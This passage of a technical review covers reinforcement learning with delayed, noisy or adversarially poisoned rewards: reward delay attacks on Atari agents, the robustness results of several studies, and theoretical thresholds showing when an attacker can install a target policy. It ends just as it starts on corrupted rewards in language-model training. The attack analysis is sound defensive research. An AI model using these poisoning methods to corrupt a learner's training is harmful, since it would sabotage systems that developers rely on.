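The standard remedy is to enlarge the state. When observations arrive $d$ steps late, the enlarged state consists of the last state the agent has seen and the $d$ actions it has taken since. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) restates the general result that any delayed problem can be converted this way into an equivalent delay-free one, and that the optimal policies of the new problem are also optimal in the original. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) gives the reward for the case where actions take effect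 late. It depends on the current state and the oldest action still waiting to take effect, not on the action the agent is choosing now. The delayed rewards in the toy problem don't depend on the action being chosen either, but in the late-action case the enlarged state includes the action that the reward does depend on.

Enlarging the state can slow learning drastically because the number of enlarged states grows exponentially with the delay (Liotet, 2023, *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*). With Pong's six actions and a delay of eight steps, each original state becomes $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, enlarged states.

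Most of this research deals with a different mismatch from the one in a reward delay attack. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022), for example, delays rewards by the same number of steps as observations, so that the agent cannot use a reward to learn about a state it has not seen yet. The agent acts on old information, but each state still arrives with its own reward. A reward delay attack delays only the rewards, so the enlarged state must include what the agent saw and did $d$ steps ago. In the toy problem, adding the last two actions to the state splits the second waiting state into one for left and one for right, and the gap returns to 1.96.

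If the learner knows the delay, it can instead attach each reward to the record from $d$ steps earlier, which takes less computation. Liotet describes an existing algorithm, dSARSA, that does something similar for late observations. It keeps the original small state but pairs each reward with the action that took effect in the last observed state, not the latest action.

A learner needs more information to handle random delays. According to Liotet, one method adds the current delay length to the enlarged state, which works only if the learner can observe the delay. Another method is for delays that follow a Poisson distribution (a standard model of random counts), and it keeps a separate set of Q-values for each possible average delay. Its designers proved that it converges, but an attacker has no reason to keep to a known distribution.

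Liotet also distinguishes delays by whether the learner can tell which step a reward belongs to. When it can, a late reward mostly slows learning, because the learner eventually credits the right action. Liotet calls the delay anonymous when the learner can't tell, and it then has the added problem of working out which action earned the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (2023) is described in the paper as the first study of partly anonymous delayed rewards in Markov decision processes, and it leaves the fully anonymous case to future work. A DQN under a reward delay attack faces the harder, fully anonymous case, since it treats every reward as belonging to the step at which it arrives.

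## When agents learn despite late or wrong rewards

In the toy problem, a late reward does little harm if the agent's state still depends on the action that earned it. Experiments on other tasks fit this prediction. Some agents learned to walk with rewards that arrived dozens of steps late, and others performed well after training on rewards that were all zero or had the wrong sign.

### Walking with late rewards

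In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied nine obstacles to practical reinforcement learning, including delay. They placed a buffer between the environment and the agent that held back every reward by the same number of steps. They used four simulated tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged or a humanoid body. The cart needs one control signal and the humanoid needs 21.

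The two learners, D4PG and DMPO, each train a policy network using a second network that estimates action values. Like DQN, they learn from stored records. Every run lasted 30,000 episodes, with five seeds per setting.

The reward delays ranged from 10 to 100 steps. Both learners mostly kept their scores until the delay reached 100 steps, although scores on the humanoid fell sooner. Late observations and late actions did more harm, even though those delays were at most 20 steps. Even the shortest reward delay, 10 steps, was longer than the eight steps that stopped the Atari agents from learning.

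Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that the learners could still credit a late reward to the action that earned it, and that this is harder with a humanoid. The kind of reward probably helped too. These tasks pay a reward at every step, and the conditions that earn it, such as standing upright, can last a long time. Suppose a body stands for 500 steps, earning 1 per step, and then lies on the floor for 500 steps, earning nothing. If every reward arrives $d$ steps late and the first $d$ steps bring 0, the average recorded reward is $1 - d/500$ for standing and $d/500$ for lying down. The gap between them is

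$$1 - \frac{2d}{500}$$

This figure is 0.97 for a delay of eight steps and 0.6 for a delay of 100, so standing still looks clearly better. A point in Pong produces a reward at only one step, so even a one-step delay puts every point's reward in the wrong record.

D4PG also uses a multi-step target, which adds up several rewards before the estimate and so can include a late one. With $n$ rewards and a constant delay $d$, its target is

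$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k-d} + \gamma^n Q(s_{t+n}, a_{t+n})$$

The agent earned the first $d$ of these rewards before step $t$, so the extra rewards help only if $n$ is larger than $d$. The published settings list $n = 51$, which would be enough for every delay up to 50 steps, though this may be a misprint, because the setting just above it is also 51. The settings for DMPO list no multi-step target, yet DMPO also learned despite delays, so long targets are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

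### Rewards paid in lump sums

Giving a learner more memory also helps. Han and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that received the sum of their ordinary rewards at random intervals of 15 to 20 steps. Plain SAC, which uses a one-step target, did worse than versions whose value estimates also used everything the agent had seen and done since the last reward.

The best versions split the estimate into two parts:

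$$Q = H(h_t) + C(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history since the last reward, $H$ is the part of the value that comes from this history, and $C$ is the part from the current step. The current action affects only $C$, so the policy update depends on $C$ alone and is less noisy. In another comparison, with rewards every 20 steps and seven runs per method, these versions scored nearly as well as an SAC agent that received a reward at every step. RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, learned slowly on the same tasks. Han and colleagues think this may be because RUDDER was built on a learner that cannot reuse old experience.

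Plain SAC and the versions with memory had the same tasks and rewards, so the difference must come from how they estimated values. But lump-sum rewards are easier to handle than the anonymous rewards of a delay attack, because each one covered exactly the steps since the previous reward, and the policy could use the number of steps elapsed.

### Atari scores withheld until the end

Most learning algorithms fail when rewards are delayed for very long. In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) used four algorithms to train agents on three Atari games, giving the whole score as a single reward at the end of each game. They tested each algorithm with and without hints from the games' instruction manuals. To produce the hints, a language model used the manual to judge whether the player should hit each kind of object, and the agent received +5 or −5 whenever it touched one.

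| Learner | Tennis | Tennis, hints | Ms. Pac-Man | Ms. Pac-Man, hints | Breakout | Breakout, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | −23 | −5 | 452 | 580 | 2 | 14 |
| PPO | −23 | −6 | 204 | 253 | 2 | 9 |
| R2D1 | −23 | −1 | 2116 | 3115 | 2 | 10 |
| Agent57 | −23 | 0 | 708 | 1000 | 2 | 38 |

Without hints, all four learners lost heavily at Tennis and scored about the same as a random player in Breakout. A2C's score of 14 in Breakout is doubtful because a second set of results in the same paper, averaged over three seeds, gives −4.5, which is an impossible score in that game.

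Although A2C and PPO are policy gradient methods, their failure is consistent with the argument that learning from whole returns tolerates late rewards. That argument assumes no discounting, and it shows only that updates point in the right direction on average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004. The total reward for a whole game is also a very noisy measure of how good any one action in it was.

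The hints were crude and did not match the score, but they arrived immediately. In these games, the agents learned more from them than from an exact score at the end.

### A guarantee for late rewards

Regret is the amount of reward a learner misses by not behaving optimally from the start. In *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward*, Mondal and Aggarwal study environments where the reward for one action can arrive in pieces over many steps. They prove that, with probability at least $1-p$, the regret of their algorithm after $T$ steps is at most

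$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/p)} + 2\,d\,(SA)^3\Big[\log_2\frac{8T}{SA}\Big]^2$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $D$, the diameter, limits the average number of steps from any state to any other. Each action earns a total reward of at most 1. The number $d$ limits how much reward can be outstanding at any moment and need not be larger than the maximum delay.

The delay appears only in the second term, so it adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. The added regret grows slowly with the length of training. In an environment with ten states and two actions, lengthening training from a million steps to a billion makes the second term only 2.4 times as large, while the first grows more than thirtyfold.

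The algorithm achieves this by rarely changing its policy. It divides training into epochs and keeps to one action per state throughout each epoch. An epoch ends once the agent has used some pair of state and action as often as in all earlier epochs together. Rewards that arrive in the wrong epoch can then distort a state's total for that epoch by at most $d$. If the agent has used a pair $N$ times, spread over $E$ epochs, delay shifts its estimated reward by at most

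$$\frac{d\,E}{N}$$

With $d = 8$, ten epochs and 1,000 uses, the error is at most 0.08. A DQN lacks this protection because it keeps trying different actions in the same state while it explores.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite list of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The rewards from different steps, including their timing, are independent of one another. This rules out an attacker who watches the agent's later actions before releasing a reward.
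- The learner knows $d$ in advance. Overestimating it makes the bound looser, while underestimating it leaves the learner with no useful guarantee.
- The learner can see which state earned each arriving reward, though not which action. Without these labels, which a DQN under a delay attack lacks, the total for an epoch mixes rewards from every state, and the proof fails.

The constants in the bound are also large. With ten states, two actions and $d = 8$, the second term is about 44 million after a million steps, although the agent could have collected a total reward of at most one million by then. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows in the long run but gives no useful guarantee for a training run of that length.

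### Rewards with the wrong value

A reward can also arrive on time but with the wrong value. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, studied random errors that turn one reward into another. Suppose every reward is +1 or −1, and an error flips its sign with probability $e$. The average received reward $\tilde r$ for a true reward $r$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = (1-2e)\,r$$

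At $e = 0.1$, rewards shrink to 80% of their true size on average, but the best policy doesn't change. At $e = 0.5$, the rewards carry no information, and above 0.5, good actions look bad.

A learner that knows $e$, the probability that a reward's sign is flipped, can divide each received reward by $1-2e$ to restore the correct average. At $e = 0.1$, a received +1 counts as 1.25. At $e = 0.7$ it counts as −2.5, because most rewards have had their signs flipped. For more than two reward values, Wang and colleagues apply the inverse of a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true reward is received as each possible value. They prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the right values. But the correction makes the rewards noisier, and by their proof learning could need up to $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many samples, which is 25 times as many at $e = 0.4$.

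If the learner does not know the error rates, it can estimate them by treating the most common reward for each state and action as the true one and counting how often the others appear. This works only if the true reward is always the same for a given state and action. A simple majority also picks the wrong reward if more than half are false.

In CartPole the true reward is +1 at every step, and errors turned some rewards into −1. A DQN trained on the uncorrected rewards scored 187 out of 200 at a noise level of 0.1 but only 17 at 0.7. If 0.7 means that 70% of rewards flip, the average reward per step is −0.4, so dropping the pole at once looks like the best policy. Correcting the rewards raised the score at 0.7 to 186 when the error rates were known and 189 when they were estimated.

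Wang and colleagues also trained PPO on Atari games. The last column shows scores with corrected rewards and known error rates.

| Game | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.7 | Noise 0.7, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1835 | 538 | 495 | 1806 |
| Carnival | 1239 | 920 | 380 | 4089 |
| Phoenix | 4609 | 2600 | 127 | 4970 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1709 | 1110 | 492 | 1448 |
| Seaquest | 849 | 409 | 0 | 493 |

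In Pong, the correction helped PPO learn to play well at noise levels from 0.6 to 0.9. An agent can therefore learn Pong from very unreliable rewards if the errors follow a fixed rule that the learner can undo.

The same correction would not undo a reward delay attack. If every reward in Pong arrives eight steps late, the agent records 0 for the steps that earned +1 or −1. Two rows of the confusion matrix are then identical, so the matrix has no inverse. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the model to errors that change which policy is best, and to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. It still describes errors with a confusion matrix, which does not show which step a misplaced reward came from.

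### Offline agents trained on false rewards

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on recorded data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in standard datasets with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on simulated robots. In Hopper, agents trained on these false rewards often did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and some beat agents trained on the true rewards.

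Offline agents can learn despite wrong rewards partly because their algorithms are pessimistic. An offline agent cannot try an unfamiliar action to see what happens, so the algorithm assigns low values to actions that might lead outside the data. One simple method subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of an action that appears $n$ times in a given state. An action with 100 examples gets a tenth of the penalty of an action with one. Even if every reward is zero, the agent learns to prefer actions that keep it in familiar situations, a tendency Li and colleagues call a survival instinct.

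An agent that stays in familiar situations performs well only if its data favours good behaviour. Most of the Hopper datasets do, because an episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings come from robots that stayed up and scored well. An agent that stays close to the data therefore also avoids falling. When Li and colleagues trained on false rewards, they removed the final step of each fall, so the fall was outside the data.

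The agents did more than copy the data. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, a pessimistic agent reached the key with any of the three false rewards, but an agent that imitated the recorded actions failed. Recordings ended early when the recorded agent touched the lava, and the pessimistic agent treated a short recording as the worst possible outcome.

Agents needed the true reward when the data lacked this bias. Every HalfCheetah recording lasts 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs, and agents with false rewards mostly did no better than the policy that generated the data. Agents with false rewards also did worse than those with true rewards on Hopper and Walker2d datasets that mixed many policies, because an agent could behave well or badly while staying within the data. One of the five algorithms, CQL, failed almost completely with false rewards on every Walker2d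 dataset.

These results do not carry over to the Atari agents, because a DQN is not pessimistic about unfamiliar actions and has to find good behaviour by exploring. Li and colleagues write that online learners lack this robustness. They also changed the values of rewards, not their timing. Their proposal to train agents on false rewards as a routine check would still be useful for delay attacks, since it would provide the test without rewards that the Atari experiments lack.

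### Comparing the experiments with the Atari attacks

The delay experiments differ from those of Sarkar and colleagues in several ways at once. Rajan and colleagues' test of DQN on Breakout is the closest match.

| Experiment | Rewards | Target | Delay in steps | State after the reward is earned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar, Pong | Rare | One-step | Fixed or varying, up to 8 or 16 | Play restarts | Failed |
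| Sarkar, Breakout | Rare | One-step | Fixed or varying, up to 8 or 16 | Mostly persists | Failed |
| Rajan, Breakout | Rare | One-step | Fixed, up to 8 | Mostly persists | Often unharmed |
| Dulac-Arnold | Every step | Multi-step for D4PG | Fixed, 10 to 100 | Mostly persists | Large drop mostly at 100 |
| Han | Every 15 to 20 steps | One-step | Varying, under 20 | Mostly persists | Near normal with added memory |
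| Wu, no hints | Once per game | Varied by learner | Up to a whole game | Game ends | Mostly failed |

The length of the delay cannot explain the difference between walking and Pong, since the walking agents faced longer delays. Frequent rewards probably help, for the reason illustrated by the example of standing and lying down. But they are not essential, because Rajan and colleagues' agents often coped with delay in Breakout, where rewards are rare. None of these experiments varied how often rewards came while keeping the delay the same. Han and colleagues' lump sums made rewards both rarer and later.

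None of them varied the number of rewards in the target while keeping everything else the same, either. Rajan and colleagues' DQN used a one-step target, so a multi-step target is also not essential, at least in Breakout. A multi-step target might matter more in Pong. With a fixed delay of eight steps, a nine-step target would be just long enough to include the reward for the current action. Training the same DQN with one-step and nine-step targets would show whether including that reward is enough to learn the game.

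Sarkar and colleagues compared constant and varying delays, using the same learner and games, and saw similar damage from both. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested only constant delays, so a walking agent might cope less well if the delay varied. The comparison by Han and colleagues is the clearest test of memory, but it was done on robots, not Atari games.

In most of the table, agents learned when an action's effects were still visible as its reward arrived, and failed when they were not. The exception is Breakout under Sarkar and colleagues' attacks, which also conflicts with Rajan and colleagues' result. A direct test of this explanation would be to add a mark to the Pong screen showing who won the last point, then deliver every reward eight steps late. If agents learned with the mark and failed without it, the lack of a visible trace would be the cause of the failure.

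## What counts as a small disturbance

Whether a reward delay attack is a small disturbance depends on the measure. Sarkar and colleagues limit only the maximum delay, partly to make the attack less obvious, and let the attacker delay any number of rewards. Xu and colleagues limit how many steps the attacker alters and by how much. A short delay applied to every reward could therefore meet the first limit but exceed the second.

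### One lost game of Pong

Suppose an untrained agent loses a game of Pong 21–0 over 1,000 decisions, or a little over a minute of play. The environment produces a reward of −1 after 21 of those decisions, about one in every 48, and 0 after the other 979.

An attacker now delivers every reward eight steps late. For most steps this changes nothing, because one 0 replaces another. But each lost point changes the rewards of two steps. The step where the point was lost gets 0 instead of −1, and the step eight later gets −1 instead of 0. The attack alters 42 steps, or about 4% of the game, although the last of these falls in the next game because it comes after the final point. The rewards still add up to −21, but all 21 that carry information about the agent's play are in the wrong record.

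The table compares this attack with three others on the same game. The total change is the sum of the changes to individual rewards, ignoring their signs.

| Disturbance | Steps altered | Total change | Largest change | Longest delay | Points moved or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward eight steps late | 42 | 42 | 1 | 8 | 21 of 21 |
| Every reward one step late | 42 | 42 | 1 | 1 | 21 of 21 |
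| Every point dropped | 21 | 21 | 1 | None | 21 of 21 |
| 0.01 added at every step | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | None | 0 of 21 |

The first two rows differ only in the longest delay. However, an agent that sees the last four images could still connect a reward to a point scored one step earlier, but not to one scored eight steps earlier. Dropping every point leaves the agent nothing to learn from, yet it changes half as many steps as delaying the points. Adding 0.01 to every reward changes every step but barely affects which action looks best.

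The percentage of altered steps also depends on how many steps in the game carry no reward. If the same 21 points were spread over 2,000 steps, the delay would alter 2% of the steps but still affect every point in the same way.

In Pong, the share of non-zero rewards moved or lost comes closest to describing the harm. But this measure fails for the walking agents of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, which received every reward late and still learned. A measure that predicted harm would have to account for the information in the agent's state when the reward arrives. Most theoretical work on reward poisoning instead studies how much an attacker has to change the rewards' values.

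### How large each change has to be

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) limits only the size of each change. The attacker may add any amount between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ to every reward, and it knows the environment and the learner's current estimates. The learner uses tabular Q-learning, keeps trying every action in every state, and gradually shrinks its step size.

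An attacker who always adds $\Delta$ raises every value by $\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \dots$, which comes to $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang and colleagues prove that no sequence of changes can push the estimates further than this from their true values in the long run. To reverse the order of two actions, the attacker can at best lower the better one and raise the worse one by this amount. If the best action leads by more than $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, the learner therefore ends up with the best policy whatever the attacker does. This gives a safe limit on $\Delta$:

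$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a\neq\pi^*(s)} Q^*(s,a)\Big]$$

Here $Q^*$ denotes the true values and $\pi^*$ the best policy. Below $\Delta_1$, both targeted and untargeted attacks fail. Three more thresholds concern a chosen target policy. Zhang and colleagues calculate all four for a corridor of five states with a discount factor of 0.9. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the far end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the near end.

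| Threshold | What it separates | Value in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$ | Below it, the agent learns the best policy | 0.0069 |
| $\Delta_2$ | Below it, the attacker cannot make the target policy last | 0.0069 |
| $\Delta_3$ | Above it, a fixed rule for false rewards installs the target policy | 0.132 |
| $\Delta_4$ | Above it, an attacker who watches the learner's estimates can do so quickly | 1 |

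At the near end of the corridor, walking the right way is worth about 0.14 more than walking into the wall. Multiplying that gap by $(1-\gamma)/2$ gives $\Delta_2$, and multiplying it by $(1+\gamma)/2$ gives $\Delta_3$, which is 19 times as large. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the ratio would be 199, so the theory leaves a wide range between the two thresholds undecided. Attacks in the corridor also worked at $\Delta = 0.1$, below $\Delta_3$, so the upper thresholds are conservative.

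Larger changes mostly made the attack faster. With changes of up to 0.2, the fixed rule left the agent off the target policy for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. With changes of up to 1, an attacker who watched the agent's estimates cut this to about 30 steps. That attacker deals with one target state at a time and uses false rewards to lure the agent there, while the fixed rule depends on the agent reaching that state by chance.

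The safe limit covers delays, since a delay adds $r_t^\alpha - r_t$ to the reward at step $t$. But in Pong the limit is too small to cover a delayed point, which changes a reward by 1. Scores lie between −21 and 21, so the values of two actions can differ by at most 42, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the safe limit is at most 0.21. The real limit is far lower, because most single moves affect the score by much less than 42 points. The gap of 0.04 that Wang and colleagues measured in Seaquest would give a limit of 0.0002.

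A delay is a smaller disturbance by this measure when rewards change gradually. If the reward changes by at most 0.0005 per step, a constant eight-step delay alters it by at most 0.004, except in the first steps of an episode. The guarantee would then hold if the best action's value exceeded every other action's by more than 0.8 in every state. A single action rarely makes that much difference, so the guarantee is not a practical defence, but gradual rewards are another reason why a delay can do less harm in walking tasks than in Pong.

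### False rewards that stay the same

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, reached a similar limit a year earlier. They work with costs, which a learner minimizes, and study an attacker who gives the same false cost every time the agent takes a given action in a given state. They call such attacks stealthy because the false costs are at least consistent. Q-learning then converges, and its final values satisfy

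$$\|\tilde Q^* - Q^*\| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|\tilde c - c\|$$

where $c$ and $\tilde c$ are the tables of true and false costs, and the double bars stand for the largest difference between two tables. To install a target policy, the attacker has to move the values at least as far as the nearest table that ranks the target's actions first. If that distance is $D$, no false costs within $(1-\gamma)D$ of the true ones can succeed. Huang and Zhu call this the robust region. Its radius is the same as $\Delta_2$ when the target names one action per state, because the cheapest way to close a gap between two actions is to move each of them halfway.

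The region is specific to one target policy. Huang and Zhu point out that a blocked attacker can switch to another policy with a smaller region. An untargeted attacker can choose any policy that performs badly enough, so the relevant radius is that of the smallest region among those policies. This radius cannot be below $\Delta_1$, but it may be well above it, because the easiest wrong policy to install might be almost as good as the best one.

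Delays break the assumption that the same state and action always bring the same reward. In Pong, they may bring 0 in one rally and −1 in another, depending on what happened eight steps before. If the delays and the agent's behaviour are stable, Kara and Yüksel's theorem shows that the learner converges as if each reward equalled its long-run average. The bound then applies to the change in those averages, which may be smaller than the change in any single reward when the delays are random.

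*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later chapter by the same two researchers, extends the bound to TD(λ), which estimates values from a mixture of short and long targets. The setting λ controls the mixture and does not change the effect of the false costs, although the length of the target can matter when rewards are late.

### How much change in total

Even if each change is small, an attacker may have to keep making changes indefinitely. The fixed rule of Zhang and colleagues, for example, alters the rewards for target actions too, so it changes a reward at every visit to a target state even after the agent has adopted the target policy. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) instead measure the total change, and they let the attacker alter a reward only when the agent departs from the target policy.

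Such an attack needs less change to the rewards per episode as it succeeds. A good learner's regret after $T$ episodes grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so it departs from the policy that looks best about $\sqrt{T}$ times. If the false rewards make the target policy look best, the total change also grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, that is 100 units over 10,000 episodes and 1,000 over a million. Rangi and colleagues prove that this much change is enough to make the learner adopt any target policy if there is no limit on the size of the false rewards. They also show that no attack can succeed against every good learner with a total that grows more slowly, because at least one existing algorithm withstands such attacks.

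An attack with a small total disturbance can still require very large changes to individual rewards. The attacker does not know how actions lead from state to state, so it makes each penalty large enough to outweigh anything the agent could earn later. With average rewards between −1 and 1 and a hundred steps left in the episode, one false reward could be about −200. A learner that rejected impossible values would detect it immediately.

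When false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, some target policies become unreachable. Rangi and colleagues give an example with two states and two steps:

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Leaving one state takes the agent to the other, and the attacker wants the agent always to stay. Starting in state 1, staying twice earns 0.25 each time, or 0.5 in total. If the agent instead leaves and then stays in state 2, the attacker can cut the reward for leaving to 0, but must keep the 0.6 for staying in state 2 because that is a target action. Leaving therefore still looks better by 0.1. A false reward of −0.2 for leaving would make staying look better, but the limits don't allow it.

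An attacker who only wants the agent to do poorly can choose a different target policy. For example, the target could be to stay on the first step, then leave if in state 1 and stay if in state 2. The attacker cuts the reward for every other choice to 0. The target then earns 1.25 starting from state 1, where the best alternative appears to earn 0.6, and 1.2 starting from state 2, where the best alternative appears to earn 1.0. The attacker can therefore install this policy, and the agent earns about 1.2 when it could have earned 2. That is still much better than the 0.5 it would earn by always staying in state 1, so whether this counts as a successful untargeted attack depends on how bad a result the attacker needs.

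### A test for resistance to cheap attacks

The margin $\epsilon^*$ that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues compute for a target policy turns this kind of calculation into a general test. The reward at step $h$ of an episode is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$, and the attacker looks for false weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that give the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ the largest margin:

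$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon \quad \text{subject to}\quad & Q^\dagger(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge \epsilon + Q^\dagger(s,a) \ \text{ for every other action } a,\\ & \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\\ & \|\theta_h^\dagger\| \le \sqrt d\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines apply only in states that the target policy visits. The equation leaves the rewards for the target policy's own actions unchanged, so the attacker alters no rewards once the agent follows that policy. The last line limits the size of the weights. Standard software can solve problems of this form when there are finitely many states and actions.

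If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker uses the false weights whenever the agent departs from the target. As the attack succeeds, it makes less change per episode, as does the attack by Rangi and colleagues. For one standard learner, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues derive a bound on the total change. The bound is proportional to $T^{3/4}/\epsilon^*$, so halving $\epsilon^*$ doubles it.

If $\epsilon^*$ is zero or negative, the environment is called intrinsically robust to that target. The protection comes from features that actions share. For example, a task might have one step and two actions, slow and fast, with speed as the only feature (0.5 for slow and 1 for fast). The true weight is 1, so slow earns 0.5 and fast earns 1. An attacker who wants the agent to go slow must keep the reward for slow at 0.5. This fixes the weight at 1, so fast still earns 1 and the margin is −0.5. If each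 action had its own feature, the attacker could cut the reward for fast to 0 and get a margin of 0.5.

The speed example also shows why an ordinary learner resists. Suppose it fits the weight by least squares, has gone slow $n$ times with true rewards and has gone fast $m$ times with false rewards that add up to $F$. Its estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.25\,n + F}{0.25\,n + m}$$

Going slow looks better only if this is negative, so $F$ must be below $-n/4$. After 20,000 slow episodes, the false rewards must total less than −5,000. Each true reward for going slow is also evidence about going fast, because the learner assumes that one weight explains both actions. The attacker has to keep outweighing that evidence, but the learner has no other built-in defence.

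The test is consistent with the earlier example from Rangi and colleagues, where it gives a margin of −0.1. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues derive a margin of $2(\Delta-\Delta_3)/(1+\gamma)$ for a table without shared features when changes are at most $\Delta$. This margin is negative at $\Delta = 0.1$ in the corridor, but Zhang and colleagues' attacks still worked there, so the formula seems to describe one way of attacking rather than the best possible one.

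### Three control tasks

Real control tasks do not come with suitable features, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a neural network to learn some. Because training the network is partly random, different runs produced different descriptions of the same task, some with a positive margin and some without. For each task, they collected 100 descriptions that the test labelled vulnerable and 100 that it labelled robust. They then attacked a learner on each for up to 20,000 episodes.

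Each target policy performs the wrong task well. The HalfCheetah robot should run backwards, the car in MountainCar should climb the opposite hill, and the pendulum should balance at 90 degrees instead of upright. The two measures were whether the total change levelled off compared with a straight line fitted to the start of the attack, and whether the agent showed the target behaviour. The table gives the share of cases that matched the prediction.

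| Task | Vulnerable: change levelled off | Vulnerable: target learned | Robust: change kept growing | Robust: target not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test predicted these attacks well, but in MountainCar 12% of the agents labelled robust still learned the target behaviour. The label also depends on how the task is described. HalfCheetah counts as vulnerable under one set of learned features and robust under another, so a designer can't conclude from a robust label that HalfCheetah itself is safe.

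Errors near the boundary are common too. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues added noise to the reward weights in small artificial environments and checked whether the verdict changed. At the highest noise level, the verdict stayed the same in at least 98% of clear cases but only 60% of cases with a margin between −0.1 and 0.1. Even small errors in the features often reversed the verdict.

We can learn little about untargeted attacks from the results for robust cases, because the measures only show whether the agent learned the attacker's behaviour. An attack on HalfCheetah counts as failed if the agent runs forwards, even if it barely moves. An agent that learned nothing useful could therefore be counted as robust.

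### An attacker content with any bad policy

Part of the theorem also applies to untargeted attacks. If even one sufficiently bad policy has a positive margin, the attacker can succeed with a small disturbance by targeting that policy. To rule this out, a defender would have to show that every sufficiently bad policy has a margin of zero or less. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are $5^{200}$ policies to check, though grouping policies that visit the same states would shorten the list. The attacker can draw policies at random and stop at the first sufficiently bad one with a positive margin.

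Even a complete check would not rule out an untargeted attack, because the theorem defines a successful attack as one that makes the agent follow a single target policy in nearly every episode. An untargeted attack could make the agent alternate between two useless policies. The agent would never perform well, but the attack would not meet the theorem's definition of success.

The theorem also counts any total disturbance that grows in proportion to training as large, however slowly it grows. An example is Breakout with false rewards that cannot go below zero and a target policy that never serves the ball. The target policy earns nothing, and no other policy can appear to earn less, so the margin cannot be positive. An attacker could still stop the agent from learning by dropping the reward for every brick, because the agent would then receive only zeros and have no reason to prefer any action.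 A random player scores about 1.7 per game, so the attacker would have to drop only one or two rewards in each game, although the total would grow for as long as training lasted.

Delays in Pong also don't count as small disturbances under the theorem, because the total change to the rewards never levels off. At 42 units per lost game, it reaches 420,000 after 10,000 such games.

### What a test for timing would need

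No one seems to have published a comparable test for attacks that change only the timing of rewards. Dropping rewards is the easiest case. If rewards are never negative and missing ones count as 0, an attacker who sees the agent's actions can cut the reward for any unwanted action to 0 by dropping it. The attacker in the two-state example needed only this to install the second target, so a reward delay attack could do the same without inventing any values.

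An attacker who has to deliver every reward is harder to analyse. A reward withheld from one action must go to a later one, so the attacker cannot set the reward for each state and action separately, as the test of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assumes. For a fixed delay and a fixed policy, one could calculate the average reward that each action would receive and check whether the best action still has the highest average. If the attacker chooses each delay, the test would also have to track the rewards not yet delivered and search over every rule for releasing them. It would give the longest delay, in steps, at which the agent still learns to play well.

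## Corrupted and shuffled rewards in language-model training

In much of the reinforcement learning that developers apply to language models, the model writes a complete answer, a program checks it, and the answer gets a single numerical reward. There is no reward timing of the kind found in Pong, so an attacker gains nothing by moving the reward a few steps within the answer, but can still do harm by giving it to a different answer.

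### One checked reward per answer

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first learns to predict existing text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it practises on questions whose answers a program can check. The program compares a maths answer with an answer key, or runs code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on this method.

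The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO scores each answer against the rest of the group. If answer $i$ receives the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

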